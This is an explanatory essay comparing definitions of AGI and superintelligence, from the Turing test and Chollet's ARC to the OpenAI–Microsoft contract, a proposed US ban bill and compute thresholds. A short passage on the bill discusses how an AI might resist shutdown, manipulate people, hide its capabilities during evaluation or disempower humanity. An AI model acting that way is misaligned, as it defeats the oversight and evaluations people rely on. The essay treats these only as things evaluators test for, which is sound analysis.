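In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the catastrophic-risk sceptic Yann LeCun, question the "general" in artificial general intelligence. They think people are specialised animals who are good at what mattered for survival and can't easily see what they are bad at.

Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player ever, but programs that are not especially hard to write can beat him easily. From this, they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that people are bad at it. Walking across a crowded room seems easy to us because evolution prepared us for it, but it is very difficult for a computer. This contrast between what is easy for people and what is easy for machines is known as Moravec's paradox.

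They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem. If every continuation of a string of zeros and ones is equally likely, half of them start with 0 and half with 1, so any method of predicting the next digit will be right half the time. A method can do better only if the strings it's given follow a pattern it's suited to. Similarly, a learner that did well in some possible worlds would have to do badly in others.

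Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, and say that the same AI shouldn't handle both protein folding and laundry.

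Measuring how fast a system learns has an advantage over checking a list of skills, because the list could go on forever. But SAI leaves most of the original choices open. The phrase "any task humans can do" brings back the human comparator and the minimum rule. Goldfeder and colleagues say they leave it to others to define which tasks are useful. Learning speed also needs a rule for aggregating across tasks. If one system learns chess in a day and laundry in a month, and another takes a week over each, neither is clearly the faster learner overall. A tester would also have to decide whether to measure speed in hours, examples or electricity.

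Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected LeCun's argument in December 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, they said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would mean acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, which nobody can do. But Hassabis holds that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and describes brains as "in fact extremely general".

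Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so we can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Kelly had made the same point about machines, noting that two computers that are equivalent with infinite time can be very different in practice.

The argument from unlimited resources doesn't prove much, because a cheap laptop with enough extra memory could also compute anything computable, and it isn't generally intelligent. The fraction of possible problems a mind can solve isn't a good measure of general intelligence either. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for giving a yes-or-no answer, a number with more than 300 digits. Nearly all of those rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise its answers, and a mind loses very little by being unable to do that for most of them.

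The best support for Hassabis is the range of things people have learned. Our ancestors had no use for calculus, sheet music or helicopters, yet people with much the same brains have mastered all three. No other animal comes close to that range. This makes "general" a fair description of human learning, as long as it means broad and not unlimited. Goldfeder and colleagues can still point to useful things we do badly or not at all, such as navigating by echo.

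How well humans play chess depends on whether they are allowed to use tools. People have learned to build machines that play better than Magnus Carlsen, and anyone with a phone can now use one to beat him. Unaided people are bad at chess compared with the best computers, but they play just as well when they can use those computers.

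## Definitions that try to fix the level

Since 1950 researchers have proposed definitions that make at least some of these choices explicit. They differ mainly in what they measure: whether a machine can pass for a person, do people's jobs, achieve goals, learn quickly, or do well on tests psychologists give to people.

### Passing for a person

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so in 1950 he replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. He was also cautious about the word "intelligence", which appears only once in his paper after the title, as the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

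Turing's imitation game settles three of the four choices. The comparator is an ordinary person, the only task is conversation, and the conditions are a few minutes of text. Turing didn't set a pass mark, but people often take one from his prediction and say a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges.

Machines now do much better than that. In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego reported that judges choosing between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and a real person took the model for the human 73% of the time. Johnson cites this result in an article for the university. Jones and Bergen had told the model to play a shy young person who used internet slang. Without that instruction, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

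ELIZA's score shows how much the result depends on the judges, who can't learn much from five minutes of small talk. The test also rewards machines for hiding what they can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player being questioned takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and is off by 100. A machine that could do anyone's job might fail the test because it answers too well. Good imitation might also be enough to pass, even if the machine couldn't do any job.

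### Doing people's jobs

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress towards human level. Nilsson preferred a general system that could learn a job through teaching and practice, as a new employee does, over thousands of separately written programs.

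This definition compares the machine with an acceptable worker in each job, which is easier to define than a typical human. But counting whole jobs can give odd results. Suppose there are 100 jobs with ten tasks each, and a machine can do nine of the ten tasks in every job. It can do 90% of the work but can't fully do any job. Employers might then give the machine those tasks and combine the rest into ten new jobs for people. The machine would have replaced 90 of the 100 workers but would still score zero, because it couldn't do any of the remaining jobs.

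Aguilera Briones objects to definitions of this kind because economic value isn't a cognitive ability. A translation program could put a translator out of work while translating worse, simply because it is free. Nilsson's test avoids part of this problem by requiring the machine's work to be acceptable, but employers decide what is acceptable, and they may accept worse work if the price is low.

Nobody has run the full test. Results on narrower tests suggest that the best systems would fail it, even for office work. 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026), a Chinese article on when AGI can be said to have arrived, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on a test closer to real office procedures. OpenAI has a test of professional work, GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, but EconoTimes'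 *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) says that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. That gap is notable because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

### Achieving goals in every possible world

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised the idealised agent AIXI, collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In 2007 they summed it up as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

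Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols mean:

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a maze, a card game or a simulated economy.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that the total reward stays between 0 and 1.
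- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

Simpler environments count for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a program ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. It also avoids the "no free lunch" theorem, because worlds without any pattern need very long programs and contribute almost nothing.

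Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On one computer, the maze program is 3 bits long and the card game program is 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. (Real programs would be much longer.) Agent A earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, and agent B earns the reverse.

Υ(A) = 0.9/8 + 0.1/64 ≈ 0.114

Υ(B) = 0.1/8 + 0.9/64 ≈ 0.027

Agent A scores about four times as high as agent B. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and therefore on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A different machine might have a built-in command for shuffling cards, so that the program for the card game took 3 bits and the one for the maze took 6. Agent B would then score 0.114 and agent A 0.027, even though neither agent had changed.

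The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight, because K is an exponent here. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. Computer scientists often dismiss the problem for this reason, which is reasonable when the programs are long and the translator is short, but here a 100-bit translator allows the weight to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. In 2015 Hutter himself, with Jan Leike, showed that a poor choice of machine could make AIXI behave very badly, and they concluded that the measure was entirely subjective.

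Nobody can calculate the score exactly either. Suppose someone has a 40-bit program that simulates a maze. To show that K is 40, they would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs will run for a very long time without producing anything, and no general method can tell which of them would eventually produce the maze. Legg and Joel Veness later estimated scores by testing agents on randomly chosen programs in one simple language, but their results still depended on that language.

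Easwaran calls Legg and Hutter's paper the best case he knows of for "universal intelligence". But their formula doesn't tell us what human level is. Nobody knows what a person would score, so we can't use it to tell whether any current system has reached that score. If one agent does better than another in every environment, though, it scores higher whatever the reference machine. A superintelligence that was better than people at everything would therefore be above the human level on this scale, even though nobody could say where that level was.

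### Learning quickly

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, argued in 2019 that most tests of AI measure the wrong thing. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his objection, a developer can buy skill at a task with enough training data, without giving the system any general ability to reason. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but its core is a ratio, averaged over many tasks:

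difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The top of the ratio measures how far the task differs from what the system has already seen. The bottom adds the relevant information the system started with to what it picked up from practice. Suppose two systems learn a board game to the same standard. The top of the ratio is 100 for both, and each starts with 10 units of relevant information, but one needs 10 more units from practice and the other needs 190. The first scores 100 ÷ (10 + 10) = 5, and the second scores 100 ÷ (10 + 190) = 0.5.

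Chollet defined these quantities using program lengths, as Legg and Hutter did, so nobody can calculate them exactly. As a practical substitute, he created ARC, a set of puzzles that need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. ARC makes the comparison with humans clearer than the formula does, because ordinary people can try the puzzles.

Systems have improved at these puzzles very quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles in the second version, according to Aguilera Briones. A year later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the third version in its more favourable harness. Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did, although ARC Prize had expected the opposite, since a machine might have to explore much more before it understood a game. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model understands how a game works, it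 generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

But the action count measures only experience within the game. Chollet's ratio also divides by prior knowledge, which for a trained model includes anything relevant it learned in training. A person who had spent years playing similar games would also need few actions, and we wouldn't take that as evidence of unusually fast learning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that outsiders don't know much about how the system works. Without knowing what its training contained, they can't work out the ratio's denominator.

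### Grading machines by level

A single line between "human-level" and "not human-level" hides a lot of variation, so in 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of levels. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* lists the six names. The standards for a general system are roughly these:

| Level | Performance on a wide range of mental tasks |
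| --- | --- |
| No AI | An ordinary program, such as a calculator |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | At least at the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least at the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The scheme compares systems with skilled adults. For writing in English, for instance, these are adults who can write English, so people who have never learned it don't lower the standard. The scheme also grades how independently people let a system work, separately from its ability. Another advantage is that it puts human level and superintelligence on the same scale, where the top level is close to Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence.

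The main gap is that a system must reach the standard on "most" tasks to count as Competent, but "most" isn't defined. A system that reached the standard on three tasks out of five would be Competent if "most" means a simple majority, but only Emerging if it means at least four out of five. Morris and colleagues described what a good set of tests would need to include but didn't supply one, so outsiders can't run the tests to settle which level a system has reached.

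In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and similar systems as Emerging and no system as Competent, the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI. Those models were far weaker than today's, so we can infer little about Astra from their ratings.

### Testing machines as psychologists test people

Psychologists have measured mental ability for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies their methods to machines. It defines an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The paper uses ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score.

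| Ability | Example of what it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Science, history and common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unfamiliar rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing a list in mind | 2% | 4% |
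| Storing long-term memories | Remembering a story or a correction later | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | Recalling facts without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Noticing what is missing from a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reacting and comparing quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

This is the most specific definition so far, because it names the comparator, lists the tasks, and deliberately excludes physical skills. It is meant to be about people, not the economy, so a high score doesn't imply that a machine can take over a particular job. Anyone can score a new model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition more durable than a fixed set of questions, but two testers may disagree.

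Five abilities account for 27 of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, while its memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve at all. Progress on one ability doesn't predict when another will start to improve, so a score above 50% doesn't show that GPT-5 had covered more than half the distance to AGI.

The equal weights are arbitrary, but GPT-5 would also fall short of the 100% required for AGI under other plausible weights. It would score 63% if we left out vision, hearing and speed, and 52% if we counted memory storage twice. Although the total is an average, a system needs full marks for every ability to reach 100%, and many people would fail that test. A deaf adult would lose most of the marks for hearing, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence.

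A deeper difficulty is that the tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. Psychologists ask people to repeat a list of numbers partly to learn about their other abilities. A computer can repeat a list of any length by copying it, which reveals very little about its other abilities. Aguilera Briones points out that a century of experience with human test-takers can't show whether scores mean the same for machines. A system might also use one ability to make up for lacking another. For example, a model that stores no new memories can appear to remember last week's conversation if its software pastes the whole conversation back in. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately to make such substitutions easier to spot, but testers still have to decide which software to allow.

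### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In February 2026, four months after GPT-5's score of 57%, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models do have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), starts with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They then remove requirements that individual people don't meet either. In their view, a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, know everything, work like a human brain or be a superintelligence.

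Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

1. Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. Expert level: gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that leading models have met the first two, and that very few people meet the third. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis nine months later might count towards the third. They also think it is unfair to ask more of a machine, because we infer that other people are intelligent from what they say and do, often from much less evidence than this.

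They and Hendrycks and colleagues both compare machines with individual people. The disagreement is largely about whether a serious gap in one ability disqualifies a system that is strong in others. A commenter on Daily Nous compares language models with people who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and denies that such deficits rule out general intelligence. This is a fair defence of the word "intelligence". But an employer deciding whether a machine can replace a worker needs to know whether it will remember what it learned the day before, so the missing 10% could be decisive.

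Other philosophers object to the argument itself. Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse critics of bias towards humans for saying that some of those things require a body. They had replied to those critics that people would consider a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio. Story accepts that such an alien might be intelligent but says it would still fail their definition. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. It concludes that the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another.

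Will Conner objected that a generally intelligent system might need to form new goals when its situation changes. Chen and colleagues grant that current models usually wait for someone to give them a task, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. In their view, a machine could therefore reach human level without goals of its own. This matters for the claim about an indifferent superintelligence, because a system must have goals to be indifferent in the sense used here.

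Tim Maudlin raised the most basic objection. A large enough look-up table could store a good reply to every possible conversation. It would behave like an intelligent person, but nobody would call it intelligent. The table is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that this doesn't matter, since the example is meant to show that behaving intelligently and being intelligent are different. We infer intelligence from behaviour in people partly because we know they are people. Similarly, a quick glance is enough to recognise an apple in most shops, but not in one that might sell wax fruit.

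This is a good reason not to define intelligence as good behaviour in conversation. Chollet's definition can exclude the table, because the table contains only prior knowledge and never learns anything. The objection is weaker against worries about what machines might do, because if a machine always produced the actions that would defeat us, we would lose whether or not it counted as intelligent.

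### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Company executives took up the philosophers' argument in September. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement included a definition, a test or a threshold.

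R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that both men had been more specific earlier in the year. Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be uneven, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Huang had said that AGI already existed, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He therefore thought his own standard had first been met months before his September announcement.

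Sam Altman, the head of Brockman's company, seemed less attached to the term. 吴 reports that shortly before the launch, Altman described it as extremely vague and nearly called it an irrelevant marketing term.

Huang also has a financial interest in the answer. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia units and that another 400,000 processors were on the way. His interest is a reason to want a definition from someone else, though it doesn't make the claim false.

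Marcus called Huang's statement a "takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He offered instead a list of ten achievements that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet in 2024, and said that Astra met one or two of them. The achievements ranged from following the plot of an unseen film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Almost no human could do all ten, so failing the list doesn't show that a machine is below human level. Marcus was also one of the 33 people who signed *A Definition of AGI*, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. A machine could therefore meet one of the standards he has used and fail the other.

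He was more positive about Astra than about calling it AGI. He found it impressive and was pleased that it seemed to build explicit models of the games it played, something he had recommended for years. He expected it to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize made the same distinction when it declined to call Astra AGI.

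Supporters and critics disagreed very little about the test results. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores, and each side quoted them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism of the special software behind the higher score, which again concerns the conditions under which a result should count.

### Immature or permanently contested

New sciences often have vague terms that later become precise. People once had only rough words for heat, and early thermometers gave inconsistent readings. Better instruments and a theory of heat then produced a scale that everyone could use. If "AGI" is vague only because the field is young, better tests should eventually lead people to agree on which systems qualify.

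Aguilera Briones doubts that they will. He compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those in politics and art. Competent people keep disagreeing about how to apply these terms because the terms both describe something and express approval of it. Two people can agree on every fact about a painting and still disagree about whether it is art. "Intelligence" also expresses approval, so people who value different abilities will define it differently. He doesn't claim that AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions.

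To compare the definitions, he graded an example of each of five kinds on how well it could settle a public argument.

| Kind of definition | Can people test it? | Does it require breadth? | Is it clear about autonomy? | Is the comparator clear? | Is it stable over time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beats people at many tasks | Partly | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replaces human work | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
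| DeepMind's levels | Partly | High | High | Partly | Partly |
| Matches an educated adult's abilities | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |
| Learns new skills efficiently | High | High | Partly | High | Partly |

He then applied them to the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many tasks. Only the first kind of definition could confirm the claim. The one based on replacing human work left it undecided for lack of evidence, and the other three didn't confirm it. The definitions that were easiest to satisfy were also the vaguest about which humans the machine had to beat.

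One person assigned these grades, as he acknowledges, and nobody has checked whether other people would assign the same ones. His evidence about AI is from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is out of date. The last kind of definition did not confirm the claim because systems solved only about a quarter of the ARC puzzles. In September 2026, Astra solved nearly all of the newer ARC puzzles under one set of conditions, but ARC Prize still didn't call it AGI.

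ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard to suit the result. But this means that a system can pass the test without meeting the definition. Aguilera Briones's rating of "High" for how easily people can test this definition therefore looks too generous. People can test whether a system solves the games, but nobody has specified which result would show that it can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person.

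So far, the September dispute supports his doubt that better tests will produce agreement. The best scores rose enormously within a year, and people who accepted the scores still disagreed about the label. Some of that disagreement could disappear, since one year isn't long. If a future system stored memories well, did most jobs acceptably and got full marks on the psychologists' abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to call it AGI, and most users of the other definitions probably would too. Maudlin could still deny that it was intelligent, because his objection isn't about performance. People will probably keep disputing the term for machines with large gaps in their abilities, which include every system so far.

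People can also end a dispute over a word without resolving it. In 2006 astronomers voted for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, though they hadn't discovered that Pluto was different from what they had thought. They had a recognised body that could hold a vote, and hardly anyone stood to gain or lose money from the result. No such body exists for AGI, and some of the people who announce its arrival would profit from being believed. Aguilera Briones therefore wants anyone who adopts a definition to ask who wrote it, who certifies that a system has met it, and who can change it afterwards.

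## Contracts and laws that depend on the definition

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract in which billions of dollars depended on who could declare AGI and by what standard. Two U.S. lawmakers now want to make building superintelligence punishable by prison, and the White House has begun calling almost all AI "superintelligence".

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clearer than "human-level" because it counts only economically valuable work and requires the systems to outperform humans at most of it. But it doesn't specify which humans, or whether "most" refers to the number of tasks or to what people pay for them.

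If the definition counts work by pay, a machine can stop meeting it by making work cheaper. Suppose that out of every $100 people spend on work, $60 goes to desk work and $40 to manual work. A machine that outperforms people at all the desk work meets the definition with a 60% share. If the machine then cuts the price of desk work by three quarters, people spend $15 on the same desk work and still spend $40 on manual work. That lowers the machine's share to 27%, so it no longer meets the definition, even though it is as capable as before.

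Under the original agreement, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. TechRadar describes this as a vague clause that only OpenAI could invoke. It gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete standard the year before: OpenAI would have reached AGI when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check profits, but until the money arrives, someone has to forecast whether the systems "could generate" it. Profit also depends on costs and competitors. If OpenAI sold $150 billion of services that cost $40 billion to provide, its $110 billion profit would meet the standard. If a rival's price cut then reduced its sales to $120 billion and its costs stayed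 the same, its profit would fall to $80 billion and it would miss the standard, even though its systems hadn't changed.

In October 2025 the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI by agreeing that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (Microsoft, 2025). In the announcement, Microsoft didn't say who would sit on the panel or what standard they would apply, and the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* adds that Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own. But if it used OpenAI's technology before a declaration, it had to stay within limits on computing power, which the companies could measure without agreeing on whether a system was AGI.

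A joint statement in February 2026 (quoted by Willison) left the definition and the process unchanged. Two months later, the companies removed AGI from the payment terms (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | Since 27 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Whether the licence is exclusive | Yes, until AGI | No |
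| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap, however the technology develops |

By the time OpenAI's president said in September that he thought the company had reached AGI, these payments no longer depended on whether it had. GPT-6 Astra probably fails the charter's test, because much paid work needs a body and the model did fairly poorly on realistic tests of office work. The profit test couldn't be applied to Astra alone, because OpenAI sells many models.

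In a contract about sharing money, fixed dates are a sensible replacement for a definition of human-level intelligence, because both sides can plan around them and neither has to prove anything about intelligence. They would be much less useful in a safety law, since nobody knows when a dangerous system will arrive.

### A ban with two tests

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra the same day. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)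 said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The bill bans any system that meets either of two tests for superintelligence. The first test compares the system with people, and the sponsors' description of it changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first described systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

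A machine exactly as good as people at everything would meet the first description but not the second. The first is in effect a definition of AGI, and a prosecutor could have used it against Astra on the day of its release, because Astra at least matches most people at mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games, and "a broad range" could mean little more than those three areas.

The second description is harder to apply to Astra, because somebody would first have to divide human thinking into domains and decide which people to compare Astra with. *A Definition of AGI* lists ten mental abilities that could serve as the domains, but a full score on them means only that a system matches a well-educated adult, so it couldn't show that Astra exceeds people.

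This vagueness would be a serious weakness in a criminal law. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. An engineer who might go to prison would have good reason to ask which domains count. Congress could fix much of this by listing the tests and pass marks in the bill or by telling the new department to do so. Any list would be somewhat arbitrary, but other laws also set somewhat arbitrary limits, such as speed limits.

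The bill's second test covers an AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government". This test doesn't require deciding which humans the machine has to match. It also applies whatever the machine's goals are, so it covers an indifferent superintelligence as well as an obedient one controlled by someone who wants to seize power. Casar warned about both "the wrong humans" and "rogue AI".

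Astra probably passes this test, since nobody has shown that it could disempower humanity, but nobody can run the test directly. Evaluators can check for some of the skills a takeover would require, such as breaking into computers, designing weapons, manipulating people and resisting shutdown. It would be reassuring if a system failed at all of these, unless it failed because of a poor harness or because it was hiding what it could do. Even a system that succeeded at all of them might be unable to combine them into a takeover. The answer also depends on how people run the system, since a million copies with internet access could do far more than one copy without it.

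The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. They are easier to test than the ability to disempower humanity, but at least the one about deception is far too broad if read literally. Even GPT-4.5 could pass for a person in a Turing test, so a ban on any capacity to deceive would cover Astra and many weaker models. Casar presumably doesn't intend this, since he said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. The department would need to specify how much deception makes a system dangerous, and in what circumstances.

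### The government's new name for AI

Six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434. It instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

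Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people define. Astra easily meets it, but so does a program that recommends films, since a machine doesn't have to be as good as a person at anything to qualify.

The same name now covers technologies that pose very different risks. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* gives the example of a report the government might publish on the risks of "super intelligence", which could be about today's chatbots or a hypothetical machine far beyond any human. The name would probably confuse readers more than courts, because the order changes no statute and the Sanders bill contains its own definition. If both were in force, a program that recommends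 films would still be legal, even though federal agencies would call it "Super Intelligence".

A new legal definition would have larger effects. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public. Kratsios could have met the deadline without anyone outside the government knowing. In late November, The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) mentioned no proposed definition. It reported Trump's announcement that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. The commission would probably need to complete formal rulemaking first, and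 companies could challenge the rule as compelled speech.

The order requires the proposed definition to reflect the capabilities in its opening section, which include amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. These two criteria are weak because a good camera also meets them. Kratsios also has to assess whether the new definition should replace the old one. If Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only very capable systems, laws that now apply to all AI could stop applying to simpler programs, such as those used to decide who gets a loan. Mondaq expects any change to affect laws on research funding and technical standards in particular.

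### Counting the operations used in training

Some laws avoid these words by counting the arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. Developers can estimate the total before they start. For a standard language model it is roughly

operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the network and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A trillion values and 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Halving the text would halve the total.

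A regulator can check the estimate against the hardware. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. At the same speed, the more than 100,000 Nvidia units that OpenAI reportedly used to train Astra would pass 10²⁶ in about a month, so Astra is almost certainly above both thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. The pause in the Sanders bill reportedly uses the same figure. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. According to Congress Docket, the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition for Congress to approve.

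That flexibility is useful because a fixed number goes out of date. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a system that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, which is below both thresholds.

A count of training operations also leaves out improvements made after training. A different harness greatly raised Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games without any further training, so Astra would fall on the same side of a computing threshold with either harness.

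### What each trigger would catch

These five invented systems show how the three kinds of trigger can give different results for the same system. To meet the trigger that compares it with people, a system has to outperform most adults in most domains.

| Invented system | Outperforms people? | Could disempower humanity? | More than 10²⁶ operations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A large system that plans, hacks and runs laboratories better than people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
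| A smaller system that has learned to copy the large one | Yes | Yes | No |
| A designer of deadly viruses that can do little else | No | Yes | No |
| An office assistant that is poor at hacking, weapons design and strategy | Yes | No | Yes |
| A very detailed weather forecaster | No | No | Yes |

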